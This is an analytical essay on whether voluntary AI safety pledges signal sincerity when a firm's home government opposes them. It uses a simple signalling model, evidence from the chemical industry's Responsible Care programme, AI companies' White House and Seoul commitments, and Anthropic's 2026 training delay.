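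If that pattern is right, AI companies have had little trouble over the Seoul commitments partly because keeping them has not yet conflicted with what the US government wants. A company that withheld a powerful model from the armed forces because of its Seoul thresholds could expect more trouble. A short delay in training a model that no government customer is waiting for would provoke the government much less.

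A firm may also face private pressure even if it is never publicly penalized. An official can phone a chief executive, and a company can decide not to sign after seeing what happened to another. The six American banks left their alliance without a judgment against any of them, and Mercedes-Benz never said publicly whether the inquiry into its competitors had kept it out of the California deal.

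## Does signing against the home government's position show that a firm means it?

A firm that signs a safety pledge its government dislikes appears to be taking a risk, which can suggest that it is sincere. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) helps explain when that inference works. It showed that employers could use a degree to identify able workers, even if the degree taught nothing useful, but only if less able workers found it harder to get. If it were equally hard for everyone, able and less able workers would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it.

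Signing a pledge shows that a firm intends to keep it if a firm without that intention would lose too much by signing. A home government's penalty falls on sincere and insincere signatories alike, so it is not obvious that defying the government shows a firm is sincere.

### A small model of signing

Suppose there are two types of firm. A sincere firm keeps any pledge it signs, and a bluffer does not. Both receive a reward R for signing, such as goodwill from customers, staff and foreign governments. Both also suffer a home penalty P, such as a lost contract or an unwelcome investigation. The sincere firm pays a compliance cost c. The bluffer saves that cost but may be found out. If q is the chance of exposure and L is the damage it would do, the bluffer's expected loss is qL. The gains from signing are therefore:

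- R − P − c for the sincere firm;
- R − P − qL for the bluffer.

A firm signs if its gain is above zero. If R = 10, c = 3, q = 0.2 and L = 20, then with no penalty the sincere firm gains R − c = 7 and the bluffer gains R − qL = 6. Both sign, so an observer learns nothing. A penalty of 6.5 lowers the sincere firm's gain to 0.5 and the bluffer's to −0.5. Only the sincere firm then signs, so an observer who sees a signature knows that the firm means it.

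If the chance of exposure halves to 0.1, the bluffer's expected loss falls to 2. That is less than the cost of compliance, so the bluffer gains more from signing than the sincere firm does, whatever the penalty. As the penalty rises, the sincere firm stops signing at 7 and the bluffer at 8, so between those two points only bluffers are willing to defy their government.

In general, signing against the home government's position distinguishes sincere firms from bluffers only when the government's penalty for signing, P, lies between R − qL and R − c. Here R is the benefit of signing, qL is a bluffer's expected loss from exposure, and c is a sincere firm's cost of compliance. That range exists only if qL is greater than c, so a hostile government cannot make a signature informative by itself.

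A government can also punish a firm for complying with a pledge rather than for signing it. For example, it might ignore a firm's pledge to withhold dangerous models, then cancel the firm's contracts when it withholds one. A bluffer avoids this penalty because it never complies. For the sincere firm, the penalty adds to c. In the original example, any addition above 1 makes compliance more burdensome than bluffing, and no penalty on signing can then separate the sincere firm from the bluffer.

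| Penalty on signing | Penalty on compliance | Chance of exposure | Sincere firm's gain | Bluffer's gain | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 7 | 6 | Both |
| 6.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Sincere firm only |
| 6.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Both |
| 7.5 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Bluffer only |
| 0 | 8 | 0.2 | −1 | 6 | Bluffer only |

The third row may be the most realistic for a pledge that the home government opposes. The government's hostility is likely to raise the penalty, P, but also to lower the risk of exposure, q, because the government has little reason to investigate firms that break the pledge. The higher penalty alone would have deterred the bluffer from signing, but the lower risk of exposure makes signing worthwhile again.

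### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that both firms get the same reward, which is unlikely. A bluffer with many foreign customers might have a reward of 12 instead of 10, and it would gain 1.5 by signing even with a penalty of 6.5 and the higher chance of exposure. An observer might take its defiance for sincerity when it actually reflects large foreign sales. Some foreign customers may also prefer a company that stands up to Washington, in which case the reward grows with the penalty.

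Compliance costs also differ between companies. A company that already does what a pledge asks would spend almost nothing extra to comply, so it can be trusted to keep its word, but signing doesn't change its conduct.

A sincere firm can also comply without signing. Some of the American banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance may have meant it when they said they would pursue climate goals on their own, so a missing signature is poor evidence of bad faith.

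Under the model, most of the American signatures on international declarations are weak evidence that the firms meant what they signed. P and q were low for both the Paris Call and the Christchurch Call, so a bluffing firm could have signed as easily as a sincere one.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two restrictions on military use is much better evidence, because a bluffer would have given them up under the Pentagon's threats. The episode also fits the model's less encouraging prediction, since OpenAI quickly made its own deal.

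### What happened when nobody checked

The best-studied voluntary programme of this kind is the American chemical industry's Responsible Care. The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created it in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but let them decide by how much. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

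King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme became cleaner. They used the reports of toxic emissions that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 were by 1996.

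Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme, as were larger and better-known firms. Members did not improve faster than non-members. Lenox later told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that members had improved significantly more slowly than the rest of the industry.

This is roughly what the model predicts when q is close to zero. Dirtier firms also had more to gain from membership, because they were more likely to face lawsuits and campaigns and could cite the programme in their defence. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", since a common standard makes good and bad firms look alike to outsiders. The dirty firms improved more slowly than one would expect if they had joined to learn from cleaner ones, which would be a more innocent explanation.

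The study measures only emissions, while the codes also covered matters such as worker safety and emergency planning. If the programme spread good practice to the whole industry, comparing members with non-members would miss that benefit. Large, dirty firms may also have had harder problems to fix, although the authors controlled for size and for fixed differences between firms.

According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's later research suggests that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears. Barnett and King found that it also reduced how much trouble at a member company spread to the wider industry. The industry gained these benefits while members showed no sign of cleaning up faster than anyone else.

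### Do outside audits help?

The chemical industry responded to the criticism by adding outside checks. It told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every Responsible Care member needed outside certification. King became more positive about the programme. The Tuck School of Business article reports his finding that members had become more likely to run environmental management systems, and that these systems were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated. The finding is encouraging, but it does not show that the audits caused the improvement, because companies with good systems may differ from others in other ways.

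The randomised trial in Bangladesh's garment factories is stronger evidence that outside enforcement changes conduct, but the buyers there could take their orders elsewhere. The Global Network Initiative has passed every company it has assessed, which suggests that an auditor who can only write a report has less influence than those buyers.

In the model, an audit raises q. It makes a signature more informative only if it raises the expected loss from exposure above the cost of compliance, and that loss also depends on L. If customers and investors ignore a bad report, even certain exposure will not deter a bluffer.

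Commitments that a government sponsors still need checking. Researchers who studied 33/50, the Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary programme for cutting toxic emissions, disagreed about how much difference it made.

### How AI companies scored on their White House pledges

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights and reporting on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence on each up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

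The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of their high score reflects a low c rather than the pledge's effect.

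The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. Eleven companies published no qualifying evidence, and the average score was about 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest scores, for labelling AI-generated images and sound, are inflated because companies that made no such models received full marks.

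These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company may protect its weights well and prefer not to explain how. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did other things that undercut them, so a company with a high score may still have acted against its commitments. Since the researchers did not score companies that had refused to sign, they could not tell what the signatories would have done without signing.

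The study's timing limits what it can show about divergence between companies and their home government. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI 20 days after the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Nobody cancelled the companies' commitments, so they remained in place under a White House that had lost interest in them. Scoring the same 30 indicators again would show whether the companies kept acting on them, but not why.

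### What became of the Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments are a better test of how companies behaved after government support faded, but the checks on them are less systematic. The simplest check is whether companies published the safety frameworks they had promised for February 2025. By March 2025, 20 companies had signed, and METR counted 12 companies with such a document, including a draft from xAI. That is a fairly good result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, although publishing a document is the easiest of the commitments to keep.

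The evidence is worse for the hardest commitment, which is to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, relying mainly on public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

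Weakening these commitments does not necessarily break the Seoul promise to hold back an intolerably risky model, because each company sets its own thresholds. But it does make that promise easier to keep.

The institute has long pressed for tougher action and its panelists share its worries, so its letter grades, the highest of which was Anthropic's C+, deserve some caution. The finding about pause commitments depends less on the reviewers' opinions, since anyone can compare an old framework with a new one.

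Factors other than Washington could also explain the change. Rivals were releasing stronger models, and a company that expects to reach a threshold soon has a new reason to move it. The grades don't follow home governments' positions either. The three companies that failed overall were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Mistral objected that the method penalised open models, whose users add their own safety controls.

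### Why no study isolates a government's refusal

None of this research measures the effect of a home government's refusal to back a pledge. The US government organized the White House commitments itself, and Responsible Care involved no dispute with the government. The Seoul commitments' American signatories did see their government's attitude change, but it changed for every American company at once, while competition and the models were also changing.

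Outside certification is easier to study because Responsible Care made it compulsory on a known date while leaving the pledge itself in place. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, some belonging to members and some not.

The nearest equivalent for AI would compare American signatories of the Seoul commitments with foreign ones before and after January 2025. But the foreign group includes companies as different as Samsung, which makes most of its money from hardware, and Mistral, a start-up. With 20 signatories this varied, a researcher could probably detect only a very large effect.

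### A costly act: Anthropic's training delay

A company can show its intentions by doing something expensive instead of signing something. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), he said that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that make its models more capable, and that their new tasks include alignment.

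Four months after reviewers criticised Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause, it voluntarily held back a model, though no pledge required it to. A company's promises can evidently be a poor guide to its conduct, since it may do more or less than it promised.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on AI progress looks much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is low because Anthropic continued its other research, which can improve the methods for the next model while pretraining waits.

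Whether the delay is a good signal depends on what the company gives up rather than what the world gains, so the forecast does not settle it. A rival could win customers during those six weeks even if the delay barely changed when dangerous capabilities arrived. But if Anthropic's other research makes up most of the lost time, its commercial loss may be small too.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had fallen below its offer price the week before. But if a delay raises a company's value, a firm that is bluffing also has a reason to announce one.

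A firm that is bluffing might also announce a delay that it needed anyway, perhaps because its chips were late. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, though METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to tell. Moving 100 engineers is harder to fake, since the engineers would know.

Amodei also made a promise that may matter more. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Lifland reports that if this continued throughout AI's transition to doing all AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These are medians from wide ranges, and Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

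### What the sceptics wanted to see

Critics had doubted Amodei's sincerity well before the delay. In June 2026 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of Anthropic's call for a global way to slow AI, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The November measures are evidence against the strongest version of that charge. But Amodei still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", so the measures are also consistent with a company that wants to go almost as fast as before.

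Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, proposed a different test, which is whether a firm is worried enough to delay its stock market listing. He observed in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's, and it went ahead in November. But postponing a listing is not clearly a sacrifice if the company can raise the money elsewhere. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would put off its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

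Amodei claims that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes does not. That seems fair. A sacrifice shows what a company was willing to give up at the time, but not what it will do next year if it has to give up ten times as much.

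A pledge has an advantage here because it at least describes future conduct. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic. He called the slowdown a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A pledge that met his description would have a high q, because outsiders could check it.

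President Trump's rejection of a slowdown adds little to the delay's value as evidence that Anthropic is committed to safety. Anthropic has suffered no known penalty for the delay and, after its dispute with the Pentagon, may have had less government goodwill to lose than its competitors. Any evidence of commitment comes from the delay's commercial cost.

### Do pledges change governments' minds?

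Even if a pledge is weak evidence of a firm's intentions, it could still matter by persuading the firm's government to follow. The United States joined the Christchurch Call two years after its companies did, but only under a new president, who would probably have joined anyway. DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs had a clearer way to influence governments, because they relied on producers to tell them whether a phase-out was feasible.

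Something similar may have happened with outside evaluators for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for slower gains in capability and promised to let such evaluators into Anthropic. Later that month, the White House accord also called for outside evaluators, and Amodei (2026) notes the similarity in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

The sequence is suggestive, but the accord also followed a run of AI security incidents, and the administration had begun to act before September. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Trump had cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary review of frontier models, fearing it would threaten America's lead, and had then signed a version of it without a ceremony. Anthropic's example may have influenced which safeguards the White House chose, but the incidents better explain why it wanted safeguards at all.

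The administration was also selective. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The accord included evaluators, which cost the government almost nothing, but its reported terms contain no commitment to pacing.

Pledges can also persuade a government to do less. Basu summarizes the accord's terms as telling companies to police themselves, and reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as proof that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. An official who already opposes regulation can cite a company's pledge as a reason not to legislate, even if the company wants a law.

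Amodei proposes that Congress require a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland reports that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, less than a quarter as long. The gap could mean that the company wants its rivals to accept a delay it won't accept itself, but a sincere company would also prefer a rule that binds everyone, because a company that waits 90 days alone may fall behind one that doesn't wait. If Anthropic publishes how much the 14 days set it back, Congress will have some evidence for judging a longer wait.
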